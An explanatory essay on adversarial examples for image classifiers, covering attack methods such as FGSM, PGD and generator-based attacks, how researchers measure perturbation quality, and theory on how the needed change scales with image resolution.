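# Visible Changes in Adversarial Images and the Missing Quality Checks on Adversarial Examples

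## Adversarial examples and what their quality means

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. The best-known one began as a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the photograph to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network of the time, which classified it as "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They then moved every colour value up or down by the same tiny amount, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, choosing for each value the direction that would most increase the network's error. GoogLeNet classified the altered picture as "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person still sees the same panda.

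Later papers show the same effect in other networks. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on image models, shows a robin that the network VGG-19 recognises with 98.23% confidence but misclassifies after changes of at most 4/255 of the brightness range. *Dithering Defense* (2026) covers vision foundation models, which are large networks that developers train once and reuse for many tasks. In one of its examples, an undefended model's output changes from "dog" at 99.9% to "cat" at 100%.

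Researchers define "adversarial example" in different ways. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, notes that the field has no standard definition and prefers the broad one in OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which covers any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake. This includes an unaltered photograph of an apple in a mesh bag if the photographer sought a setting that would confuse the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, stays closer to the original usage and describes adversarial examples as similar to an original sample, for instance by some measure of distance. The narrower definition suits a discussion of quality because one can examine what the alteration did to the original.

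### How the attack works

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns a probability for each possible label. For a grey image, the numbers are pixel brightnesses, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scales to the range 0 to 1. A colour image has three numbers per pixel. The probabilities add up to 1, and the classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability.

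Developers train such a network with the help of a loss, written J(θ, x, y). Here x is the image, y its correct label and θ the network's internal weights. The loss is low when the network gives the correct label a high probability and high when it does not. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts θ to bring the loss down. An attacker does the reverse, holding θ fixed and adjusting the image to push the loss up. Calculus supplies the direction: the gradient of the loss with respect to x gives, for every brightness value, the effect of a slight increase. The panda attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, uses only the sign of each of those numbers:

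x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The perturbation is the difference between x′ and x, and the budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any one value. Changing a single value by this much would have almost no effect, but a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and the effects add up if every value moves in a harmful direction. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out, so a network can classify a grainy photograph correctly and still misclassify an adversarial image.

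Researchers mostly use three distances to measure the size of a perturbation. For example, if an attacker changes the pixel brightnesses of a three-pixel grey image from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 to 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, the perturbation is (0, 0.3, −0.4).

- L0 counts the pixels that changed, so it is 2.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(0² + 0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single value, 0.4.

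Another attacker might instead change all three pixels by 0.25 each. L0 rises to 3, while L2 falls to about 0.43 and L∞ to 0.25, so which attack made the smaller change depends on the distance used. All three distances also ignore where in the picture the changes fall. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance perfectly matches human judgements of similarity, and they left the search for a better one to later work.

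A norm-bounded attack must keep one of these distances under a set limit. An unrestricted attack has no such limit on pixels, so it may recolour the picture or have an image generator redraw it.

### What the attacker knows and what the defender can do

The panda attack is a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows the network's design and weights and can compute the gradient directly. An attacker without that knowledge can use a transfer attack, which means building the image on another model and trying it on the target. This often works because networks trained on the same task tend to make similar mistakes. OpenAI describes a version in which the attacker trains the other model to imitate the target, using the target's outputs for chosen inputs.

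A targeted attack tries to make the model give one particular wrong answer. Goodfellow gives the example of someone trying to get past face recognition into a secure building. A random misidentification would not help, because the system has to identify them as a person with access. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer. The panda formula is untargeted because it only pushes the image away from "panda", and the model happened to answer "gibbon". An attack's success rate is the share of attempted inputs on which it causes the intended error.

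The main defence is adversarial training. The developer keeps generating adversarial examples against the network during training and teaches it to label them correctly. A model trained this way is called a defended model. In the 2014 experiments, adversarial training cut a digit-reading network's error rate on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. NIST lists reduced accuracy among the method's drawbacks, although the digit network became slightly more accurate on ordinary images.

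### Three datasets and three kinds of complexity

Most image experiments use one of three datasets. MNIST contains grey images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels, in ten classes. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 by 32 pixels, also in ten classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs in many sizes, which experimenters usually shrink and then crop to 224 by 224 pixels. Each image consists of 784 numbers in MNIST, 3,072 in CIFAR-10 and, after cropping, 150,528 in ImageNet.

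ImageNet is more complex than MNIST in resolution, number of classes and variety of content, and there is no reason to expect these to affect an attack in the same way. Higher resolution gives the attacker more values to change. More classes mean more wrong classes that might be close to the original image. Content matters to the viewer as much as to the model. An MNIST pixel is nearly always either ink or blank paper, so people can read a digit easily after changes that would ruin a photograph. Because all three differ between ImageNet and MNIST, comparing the two datasets cannot show which one made a difference.

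### Four things that "quality" can mean

When researchers write that an adversarial image is of high quality, they may have any of four requirements in mind.

- Closeness: how little the altered image differs from the original on a stated measure, such as L2.
- Imperceptibility: how far people fail to notice that someone altered the image.
- Label validity: whether people still give the image its original label.
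- Naturalness: whether the image looks like ordinary data to someone who has not seen the original.

A computer can calculate closeness exactly, but scores such as SSIM and LPIPS can only estimate the other three requirements, which depend on people. An image can meet any one of these requirements and fail another, and such cases are not unusual.

Nobody will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, and its label will still be correct, but the shift is large by the usual distance measures. Wherever a dark edge meets a bright background, a dark pixel replaces a bright one, so the L∞ distance can approach the whole brightness range. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (Borji, 2022) makes this point about small shifts and rotations in general. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports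 that rotating photographs of scenes by 2° moved them by a median L2 distance of 50 at the network's input, further than any of the paper's changes to brightness, contrast, noise, blur or compression. A screening check still assigned the original class to all 420 images it covered.

Such shifts can also serve as attacks. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) let an adversary choose the direction of a one-pixel shift on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The predicted class changed for about 14% of them with ResNet-50, a standard network, and for about 7% with DINOv2, a much more heavily trained one. These figures count any change of class, including from one wrong label to another. An earlier paper, *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018), reported 30% for the networks of that time, using a fixed shift with no search. Many of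 these shifted images would be too far from their originals to be allowed in a norm-bounded attack with a small budget.

Recolouring fails differently. In *The Confusion is Real* (2026), the researchers repainted the leaves green by hand in photographs of autumn maples, and two of ResNet-50's predictions switched from maple to oak. A green maple looks natural and is still a maple, so the label remains correct. But the change is obvious next to the original, and the pixel distance is large. The test used only a handful of images and was not a systematic attack, though attacks that search for such colours exist. *Scale-free and Task-agnostic Attack* (2022), which adds generated patterns to images, aims for the same combination and describes its results as "noticeable but natural to human eyes".

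Whether the viewer has the original therefore matters a good deal. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing unrestricted attacks with human viewers, defines imperceptibility for a viewer who sees the image alone. People rate how modified it seems, and the average rating has to stay within a set tolerance of the average for real images. Imperceptibility defined this way is nearly the same as naturalness. When the original is shown beside the altered image, viewers may notice the change even if the altered image looks natural, as with the maple. *SCOOTER* also compares altered images with the source data rather than with an ideal photograph. This seems right, because many ImageNet pictures are old, badly lit and low in resolution, and an altered image should not have to look better than the rest of the dataset.

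Faint noise can stay within a strict distance limit and still be visible. Suppose an attacker adds the same noise to a photograph of foliage and to one of a clear blue sky. Both images end up equally far from their originals, but the detail in the leaves hides the noise, while on the flat sky it may show as speckle. Borji observes that perturbations are easier to notice on sketches because they lack background texture. That observation comes from example pictures rather than a viewing experiment, but the same reasoning applies to the sky. If the speckle is visible, the sky image fails on imperceptibility but still passes on closeness and label validity. It may well pass on naturalness too, since someone who never saw the original could attribute the speckle to the camera.

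The digits show how label validity can fail. Goodfellow searched MNIST for the closest images of different digits, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. By L2 the closest pair was a 4 and a 9, only 2.83 apart, while random noise that left a 4 clearly recognizable measured 4.8. An L2 budget large enough to allow that noise therefore also allows an attacker to redraw the 4 as a 9. By L∞ the noise is the smaller change, at 0.3 against 1.0 for the redrawing, which is one of Goodfellow's reasons for discouraging L2. The redrawn digit is close to its original and looks entirely natural, but it is no longer an adversarial example, because a model that labels it "9" is correct. A success rate computed without human checks would still count it as a successful attack. *AdvDiff* (2023), which makes adversarial images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, had 20 people look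 for digits whose true label had changed in this way.

### Two open questions

Adversarial changes are usually described as invisible to people, a description Guo and colleagues repeat, and sometimes they are. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet network by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. But Guo and colleagues also note that stronger perturbations tend to be more successful and more visible, so an attacker facing a difficult model has a reason to accept visible changes. One proposed explanation for visible changes is that complex datasets force them. The evidence so far doesn't fit the simplest version of that idea well, because the panda and the lowest-bit attack both come from ImageNet. In the 2014 paper, the budgets even shrink as the datasets grow, from 0.25 on MNIST to 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.007 on ImageNet. That comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers picked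 those budgets without searching for the smallest that would work, and the models and brightness scales differed.

The process of making adversarial examples includes few checks on image quality. Khormali, Nyang and Mohaisen (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with an Optimized Quality*, knew of no earlier attack that guaranteed image quality during generation. They distinguish this from measuring quality afterwards, which some researchers had done. *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning* (2019) had already called for measuring perceptual quality when image generators make the examples, because the samples are often of limited quality. Yet in their review of unrestricted attacks, Fazlija and colleagues found that many papers did not evaluate image quality and that others relied only on automated scores.

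Part of the reason may be the purpose of the norm budget. According to Goodfellow, the budget lets researchers assume that an altered image keeps its original label, so they need not pay people to label every one. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the perturbation must be small so that it is imperceptible. If Goodfellow is right, the norm budget was never meant as a check on visibility, though many readers take it for one. Borji doubts that attackers need to hide their changes at all, since nobody looks at the pictures when a system verifies millions of faces automatically.

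## What generation methods limit and what they leave unchecked

Most attacks are searches in which a computer tries many altered versions of an image and keeps the one that scores best on a formula called the objective. If the objective doesn't penalize ugliness, the search can return an ugly image. Some objectives include the pixel distance between the original and altered images, others measure distance in another space, and a few set no limit on the change.

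### Attacks with a pixel budget

The panda attack, or fast gradient sign method (FGSM), belongs to a family that works on this problem:

maximise J(θ, x′, y) subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

J is again the network's loss and ε the budget. FGSM takes one step of exactly that size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random point within the budget and takes many smaller steps of size α:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₜ, y)))

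The clip operation takes any pixel value that has changed by more than the budget and moves it back to the nearest allowed value. If a pixel starts at 0.500 with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) and a step raises it to 0.540, clipping lowers it to 0.531.

The constraint is the only part of this problem that concerns the image's appearance, and it applies the same limit to blue sky as to foliage. In *Perception Improvement for Free*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020) attribute the poor look of many adversarial images to this uniform limit, because people judge a pixel by its surroundings. The objective also does not favor changes smaller than the limit. A model may already be wrong at 2/255, but the search continues because the loss can usually go higher.

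How much change does a budget allow? One common measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is given in decibels and is higher for closer images:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared change per colour value, usually on a scale of 0 to 255. If every value changes by 8, the MSE is 64 and the PSNR is 30.1 dB, whatever the size of the image. L2 distance uses a sum rather than an average, so it grows with the number of values n. On a scale of 0 to 1, the same change gives an L2 distance of 8/255 × √n, which is 1.74 for a CIFAR-10 image and 12.2 for an ImageNet crop.

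| Change to every value | PSNR at any size | L2 at 32×32 | L2 at 224×224 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 36.1 dB | 0.87 | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 30.1 dB | 1.74 | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 24.0 dB | 3.48 | 24.3 |

Doubling the budget doubles the L2 distance and lowers PSNR by about 6 dB. At every budget, the L2 distance is seven times larger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, so someone who looked only at L2 could conclude that the ImageNet attack made changes seven times larger, even though each value had moved by the same amount. Conversely, an L2 budget of 1.74 allows a change of 8 brightness levels per value on CIFAR-10 but only a little over 1 on ImageNet, if the attacker spreads the change evenly.

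*Hide and Seek* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran ten attacks of this kind on images from six datasets, with a default budget of 8/255. FGSM images had an average PSNR of 30.4 dB and an average MSE of 59.2, close to the theoretical 64. About 99% of their values changed, by an average of 7.6 levels. The small shortfall is consistent with clipping, since a nearly white pixel cannot become 8 levels brighter. PGD images had a higher average PSNR of 32.8 dB under the same budget because many of their values changed by less than the limit.

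For FGSM, PSNR adds almost no information beyond the stated perturbation budget. More generally, an image's PSNR depends only on its L2 distance and its size, so PSNR is no better than L2 at distinguishing speckles in sky from speckles in leaves.

### Attacks that minimise the distance

Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the smallest change that works. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Enhanced Attacks on Defensively Distilled Deep Neural Networks*, explain its two parts, which one can write as

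minimise ‖δ‖₂ + c · l(x + δ)

Here δ is the perturbation and c sets the balance between the parts. The second part measures how far the model still is from the wrong answer the attacker wants:

l(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z is the list of scores that the network computes before it turns them into probabilities, and t is the target class. Suppose the attacker wants a photograph of a horse classified as "truck", and the network scores "horse" at 7 and "truck" at 4. Then l is 3, and it falls to zero when the two scores are equal. If κ is zero, raising the "truck" score further doesn't reduce l, so the attacker can focus on shrinking the perturbation. With a higher κ, "truck" must lead by a clear margin, which makes the image more likely to fool other models but generally requires a larger change.

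The first term concerns quality in the sense of closeness to the original image. Unlike a budget, it rewards every reduction in the perturbation. In Liu, Li and colleagues' tests, this attack averaged 44.3 dB, and its MSE of 3.7 was about a sixteenth of FGSM's.

But the distance term sets no maximum. If an image is hard to attack, the search accepts a change of any size that works, and an average can hide such cases. DeepFool, which also looks for a small change that causes a wrong answer, had an average PSNR of 41.0 dB in the same tests. Its average MSE was 24.6, but an image with that MSE would have a PSNR of only 34.2 dB. Such a gap appears when some images change far more than the rest, because a few large errors raise an average MSE much more than they lower an average PSNR.

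Liu, Zhang and colleagues kept the misclassification part for their own attack but replaced the distance term with a fixed limit per pixel, mainly for speed. They wrote that this limit could guarantee visual quality, and their results make that plausible for the case they tested. A limit of 1/255 was enough for a success rate above 70% on an ImageNet network, and no image needed more than 2/255. But those images stayed clean because the limit was small, and the same formula would also allow a limit of 16/255.

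### Attacks through an image generator

An image generator turns a short list of numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Two older types are common in this literature. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator is trained against a second network that is trained to distinguish generated pictures from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) is trained to compress images into codes and rebuild them with a decoder. An attacker can find the code for a photograph, change it slightly and turn the new code back into a picture. A good generator is supposed to produce only plausible pictures, so the output should look natural.

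Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, did this with a GAN. They also trained an inverter, I, which estimates the code for a given image. With G as the generator and f as the classifier's answer, their objective is

minimise ‖z′ − I(x)‖ subject to f(G(z′)) ≠ f(x)

The method samples codes at random around I(x) and widens the range until a decoded picture changes the classifier's answer. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left pixel distance out of the objective because it is a poor guide to what a picture means. Naturalness then depends on the generator, and they acknowledge that GANs' capabilities directly affect the examples' quality. They also assume that a small enough shift in the code preserves the label, but the search does not check this.

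Dia, Barshan and Babanezhad (2019), in *Manifold Preserving Adversarial Learning*, used a model of the VAE type. (The paper also appeared as *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Learning*.) They put pixel distance back, as part of the loss. A later version by Kariyappa and Dia, in *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Examples*, shows the trade-off more plainly:

minimise −log P(y′ | x′) + λ · ‖x − x′‖₂

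The first term falls as the model becomes more confident in a wrong class y′, and λ is the weight on pixel distance. Both papers also state a maximum distance, but they enforce it through the loss. In effect, this only penalizes distance, so the search can accept a larger distance if it increases misclassification enough.

Dia and colleagues attacked two certified defences for MNIST, which are networks with a mathematical proof that limits how often attacks can succeed. For perturbations of up to 0.1 per pixel, the proofs cap the success rate at 35% for one network and 5.8% for the other, but the reported rates were 95.2% and 96.8%. If the proofs apply to the networks tested, these rates are impossible for images within the limit, so the likeliest explanation is that most of the images exceeded it. Kariyappa and Dia later gave a limit of about 1.2, not 0.1, for an attack on the second defence,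 which is more than any pixel can change if brightness runs from 0 to 1.

### Why complex images change so much

An image that passes through a generator can change before any attack begins. Write z for the code of the original image and z′ for the shifted code. The triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, gives

‖x − G(z′)‖ ≤ ‖x − G(z)‖ + ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖

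The first term on the right is the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the picture the generator rebuilds from the unshifted code. The second is the effect of the attack. If a generator cannot reproduce the lettering on a shop sign, the lettering will be wrong even without an attack.

This sets only an upper limit on the change, since the two parts could partly cancel. The same rule gives a lower limit equal to the difference between the two parts. With a reconstruction error of 5 and an attack effect of 1, the total must be between 4 and 6. So if the generator models the data poorly, the result won't be close to the original even when the attack's effect is small.

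A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values. If the generator is typically off by 0.05 on each value, about 13 brightness levels, the reconstruction error is 5.5 in L2 distance. Moving every value by 8/255 would give 3.5, so reconstruction alone would change the image more than that, even without an attack.

Reconstruction is likely to be worse for complex data. Dia and colleagues used codes of 100 numbers for all their image datasets, which is about 8 pixel values per number on MNIST (handwritten digits), 31 on SVHN (photographed house numbers) and 123 on CelebA (faces). These ratios are a crude guide because neighbouring pixels resemble each other and faces are fairly regular. But the code for a photograph must also describe background, lighting and texture, which are nearly absent from handwritten digits.

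Dia and colleagues showed the right comparison by printing originals, clean reconstructions and adversarial images together. On MNIST, both the reconstructions and the adversarial images looked realistic to them, with some artefacts in the adversarial ones. Their numerical measure of the change is less useful. They report average shifts in the latent code of 0.004 for MNIST, 0.026 for CelebA and 0.033 for SVHN, and call them imperceptible. But viewers see the decoded image, which a small shift in the latent code can change a lot, and the measure leaves out reconstruction error.

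In the pilot study that Kariyappa and Dia report, ten people answered yes-or-no questions about whether the adversarial images were "semantically sound" and whether they were similar to the originals. For CelebA, every answer to both questions was yes. For SVHN, 94.3% of answers to the first question and 96.8% of answers to the second were yes. These ratings give no sign that viewers saw large changes, but they are weak evidence that the changes were small, because the second question asked about similarity "perceptually or in meaning". A rater could therefore answer yes for a noticeably different face. The study also doesn't report ratings for the clean reconstructions, which would have helped to separate the generator's errors from the attack's.

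Zhao and colleagues' pictures of churches and towers are clearer examples of large changes. Their generator made images of 64 by 64 pixels from codes of 128 numbers, or 96 pixel values per number. To change the label from "church" to "tower", the attack sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings and in one case turned a tree into a tower. To change "tower" to "church", it turned a woman standing near the Eiffel Tower into a building. Anyone comparing these images with the originals would notice the changes. The original label is also doubtful, because "tower" may be correct for a picture that has gained one. The researchers considered the changes natural for such scenes, but their human study covered only digits and text.

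The digit results suggest that quality depends on the target classifier as well as the generator. With 20 digits and 13 responses to each question, people judged that 88% of the images made against a simple classifier looked handwritten, compared with 71% for LeNet, a more accurate network. LeNet also required a larger average shift in the code (1.61 versus 1.24). The study is small, but it fits the idea that an attacker gives up some quality to fool a better model.

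Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated images from scratch. These images have no original to be compared with, so the only checks left are whether people agree on the label and find the image natural. Song and colleagues asked crowd workers for labels. In a later comparison on MNIST, run by Kariyappa and Dia, raters called 85.7% of the images from this method sound, compared with 97.9% for Zhao and colleagues' method, 75.2% for PGD, and 100% for Kariyappa and Dia's own method.

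### Recolouring and diffusion

Recolouring attacks can have the simplest objective of all. Hosseini and Poovendran's *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (2018) uses a format that stores each pixel as hue, saturation and brightness. The attack adds random shifts h and s to the first two until the model makes a mistake:

find h and s such that f(recolour(x; h, s)) ≠ y

Brightness stays the same, so shapes and edges mostly remain, and people can usually still name the object. Nothing else limits the change, and the paper describes its images as "arbitrarily perturbed". A hue shift that turns pure red into pure green moves two of the pixel's three colour values across their full range. The objective also doesn't depend on whether the object that turns green is a car or a face.

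Some later attacks restrict which parts of the picture may change colour. Fazlija and colleagues describe one that recolours only regions where many colours look natural, such as a wall in the background. This probably helps the image look natural, but it does not limit pixel distance. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2019), by Joshi and colleagues, uses a generator to change only particular attributes of the image. Its stated aim is images that may be "perceptibly different, but still natural-looking", so a visible change does not count as a failure.

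Diffusion models are a newer type of generator that forms a picture by removing noise in steps. Many attacks based on them again alter a latent representation and decode it. With D as the decoding process, a typical version is

maximise J(θ, D(z + δ), y), sometimes subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This resembles the PGD problem, but the budget, where there is one, applies to the latent representation. Fazlija and colleagues point out that the pixels remain unconstrained. If decoding can magnify a shift by a factor of up to K, the pixels may change by as much as K · ε, and the objective does not limit K. A better generator reduces the reconstruction error but still leaves the pixels unconstrained. Only a viewing study can show whether people notice the resulting changes.

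### How often researchers check

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms such as L2 and L∞ in their attacks. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, another 20% assumed without giving evidence that the norms match human perception, and the rest offered no justification. Each of the 27 had more than 100 citations, so using pixel norms was common practice in influential work, at least up to 2019.

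For unrestricted attacks, which don't use a norm to limit changes to the image, Fazlija and colleagues cite three papers that didn't evaluate image quality, including the two recolouring and attribute papers by Hosseini and Joshi. They cite six more that used only automated scores and seven that asked people. These are examples from a literature review, so the counts don't show what share of all papers took each approach. Fazlija and colleagues think that none of the seven studies with human participants measured imperceptibility adequately. Common omissions included attention checks and an advance calculation of how many participants the study needed.

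Liu, Li and colleagues similarly say that attack papers rarely measure the stealth they claim, and Wang and colleagues say that earlier studies neglected perceptual quality. Both groups had some reason to stress the gap because they were introducing a new study or method, but Sen and colleagues' count is consistent with their account.

Norms take almost no computation, and an attack can enforce an L∞ limit by clipping. They also make papers comparable, since two attacks with an L∞ limit of 8/255 are under the same restriction. Dia and colleagues had no such shared limit when they considered using automated quality scores to compare their images with those of Song and of Zhao, and they decided that a fair comparison was not possible because the attacks had different goals and targets. Norms also make proofs possible. A certified defence covers every image within a stated distance, and nobody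 has an equally exact definition of the images whose changes people would fail to notice.

Not all of these reasons favour a uniform limit. Wang and colleagues set a different limit for each pixel, based on a model of human vision, and clipping can enforce such limits just as easily. The reasons also don't explain why a researcher who generates images under a norm would not check their quality afterwards.

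The usual explanation for the missing checks is the cost of human studies. Cost is a serious obstacle during generation, because a 40-step attack on 1,000 images would need 40,000 judgements if people checked every step. Their answers also would not provide a gradient for the search to follow. Checking only the finished images is much cheaper. Fazlija and colleagues recommend an 18-minute session at about £9 an hour, or £2.70 per person. At that rate, their study of 346 people would cost roughly £930 before fees. Sen and colleagues paid 68 people $5 each, a total of $340, though they had to discard 26 participants who failed attention checks. Designing a sound study and getting ethical approval also take time. But the payments are small enough that I put more weight on the reason Sen and colleagues found in half of the papers, that everyone else was using norms.

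## Theory and resolution experiments on how far an image must change

An adversarial perturbation has to be large enough to change the model's answer, no matter what quantity the attack's objective limits. If that minimum size grew with image complexity, visible changes on complex datasets would be unavoidable. Researchers have studied resolution more closely than any other aspect of complexity, and on ordinary networks the minimum change per pixel shrinks as resolution rises.

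### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to the behaviour of linear models. A linear model multiplies every colour value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If w is the list of weights and δ the perturbation, the score of the altered image is

w · (x + δ) = w · x + w · δ

An attacker who may change each value by ε does best to raise the values with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. Every change then pushes the score the same way. If there are n values and the average size of a weight is m, the score shifts by

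w · δ = ε · m · n

The budget ε doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the shift grows with n. For example, if m is 0.01 and ε is 1/255, the score shifts by 0.12 for a CIFAR-10 image and by 5.9 for an ImageNet crop. Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect in a linear model trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, whose error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with a budget of 0.25. Deep networks are not linear, but developers build them from nearly linear parts because these are easier to train, so the same calculation should roughly hold for small changes.

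The formula overstates the growth, however. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out that developers start training with smaller weights when there are more inputs, typically about 1/√n. With m = 1/√n, the shift is ε · √n. An ImageNet crop has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, so the same ε shifts the score 7 times as far rather than 49. An attacker can therefore get the same shift by changing each value a seventh as much, but the L2 distance stays the same because 49 times as many values change.

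Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this growth for many standard network designs before training, then checked it after training. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained a network with the same number of weights on each size. The networks classified unaltered images equally well at every size, but those trained on larger images were easier to fool, and the sensitivity of their loss grew with √n as predicted. Adversarial training weakened this dependence, and strong adversarial training removed it. The researchers also shrank 256-pixel ImageNet photographs from 12 classes, and vulnerability again rose with image size.

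Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a sharper proof for convolutional networks, which most image classifiers used for years. For a random, untrained network that chooses between two classes, one step along the gradient changes the answer with a probability of at least 95%. The L2 length of that step depends on the network's design but not on the size of the image. For a typical image, no attack could succeed with a much smaller change. The proof requires a fixed number of layers and does not cover trained networks.

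Evidence from trained networks also suggests that the sum behaves as a linear model predicts. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) let attacks change only a random share of an image's values. The linear formula predicts that an attacker who controls a quarter of the values needs four times the L∞ budget, or twice the L2 budget, to succeed as often as one who controls them all. The formula's predictions held closely for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, success fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about a tenth of the values. The experiment supports the linear explanation but doesn't test resolution directly, because it kept image size fixed.

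### A theorem about every classifier

The linear argument concerns networks as people build them. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, asked whether any classifier at all could do better. They treat an image as a point in a cube that has one dimension per colour value, with each value between 0 and 1. A classifier divides this cube into regions, one for each label. For a given class, the theorem assumes that:

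- the classifier gives every point in the cube a label;
- the region with this class's label fills at most half of the cube;
- the class has a finite peak density, U.

Density measures how tightly the images of a class are clustered. If they were spread evenly, U would be 1 over the whole cube, 2 over half of it, and a million over a millionth of it.

Now pick an image of the class at random. Either the classifier already gets it wrong, or an adversarial example lies within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

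1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

(The published theorem has 2πε² in the exponent. The proof gives the version above, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, point out.)

If U = 1 and ε = 1, then exp(−π) is 0.0432, dividing by 2π gives 0.0069, and the guarantee is 99.3%. This case is artificial, because a class with U = 1 is pure noise, and the classifier must already get at least half of it wrong. With U = 2, a perfect classifier is possible, and the guarantee is still 98.6%.

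A simple example shows why the distances are so short. Suppose a classifier labels images "bright" or "dark" by whether their average brightness is above or below mid-grey. In a random image with many pixel values, the bright and dark ones almost cancel out, so the average is very close to mid-grey. With more values the average gets closer still, but shifting them all by a given amount requires a larger L2 distance. These two effects balance, so the typical distance to the boundary is about 0.29 at any resolution, and more than 99.9% of random images lie within a distance of 1. The theorem shows that no other way of dividing the cube in half can keep many points much farther from the boundary.

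What does an L2 distance of 1 look like? If the attacker spreads it evenly, each value moves by 1/√n:

| Image size | Values | Change per value | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32×32 | 3,072 | 4.6 levels out of 255 | 34.9 dB |
| 224×224 | 150,528 | 0.66 levels out of 255 | 51.8 dB |

The change at 224×224 is smaller than one level, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. An attacker who had to save the file could instead move 43% of the values by one level each. Since n doesn't appear in the bound, the guaranteed change per pixel keeps shrinking as resolution rises if U stays the same.

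A large U makes little difference if it stays fixed as the number of values grows. Raising U from 1 to ten billion only increases the distance that guarantees a 99% chance from about 0.95 to 2.8. The guarantee becomes useless only if U grows exponentially with the number of values.

### Enlarged digits and complex photographs

High-resolution datasets usually have more complex content too. To separate the effect of resolution from that of complexity, Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels. With ordinary training, networks for the enlarged digits were far easier to fool than a network for the original digits.

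But the researchers also proved that enlargement doesn't make the best possible classifier easier to fool, because it could average each block back into one pixel before reading the digit. For blocks of 2 by 2 pixels, averaging reduces the L2 size of any perturbation by at least half. Fooling every classifier at 56×56 therefore takes twice the L2 distance needed at 28×28, which is the same change per pixel. The distance needed to fool networks with adversarial training also roughly doubled from 28 to 56 pixels and again from 56 to 112. The extra weakness of the ordinary networks therefore came from their training, not from the larger images.

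They then compared the 56×56 digits with CIFAR-10. Images in the two datasets have almost the same number of values (3,136 and 3,072), and both datasets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 network was much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the difference to U. In the digits, neighbouring pixels nearly always match, so the images of a class are concentrated in a small part of the cube and U is high. The photographs vary more, which suggests a lower U, and the researchers informally treat a low U as a sign of complex images. On this reading, complex images need smaller changes than simple ones, which is the opposite of what the claim about visible changes would require.

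But the comparison is weak evidence for that conclusion, because Shafahi and colleagues did not measure U for either dataset, and the datasets differ in more than complexity. Digit images are nearly pure black and white, so turning one digit into another means changing many pixel values across most of their range. Photographs of a cat and a dog can have much more similar colours. This difference in contrast could make CIFAR-10 easier to attack regardless of its peak density.

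### Why the theorem may not apply to photographs

Nearly all points in the cube look like television static, and photographs occupy only a tiny part of it. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a classifier can resist every L2 change up to a given size only if at least one class is similarly concentrated, with nearly all its images in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as n grows. This condition isn't sufficient, because two classes could lie in the same region. If the regions are also far enough apart, a robust classifier must exist.

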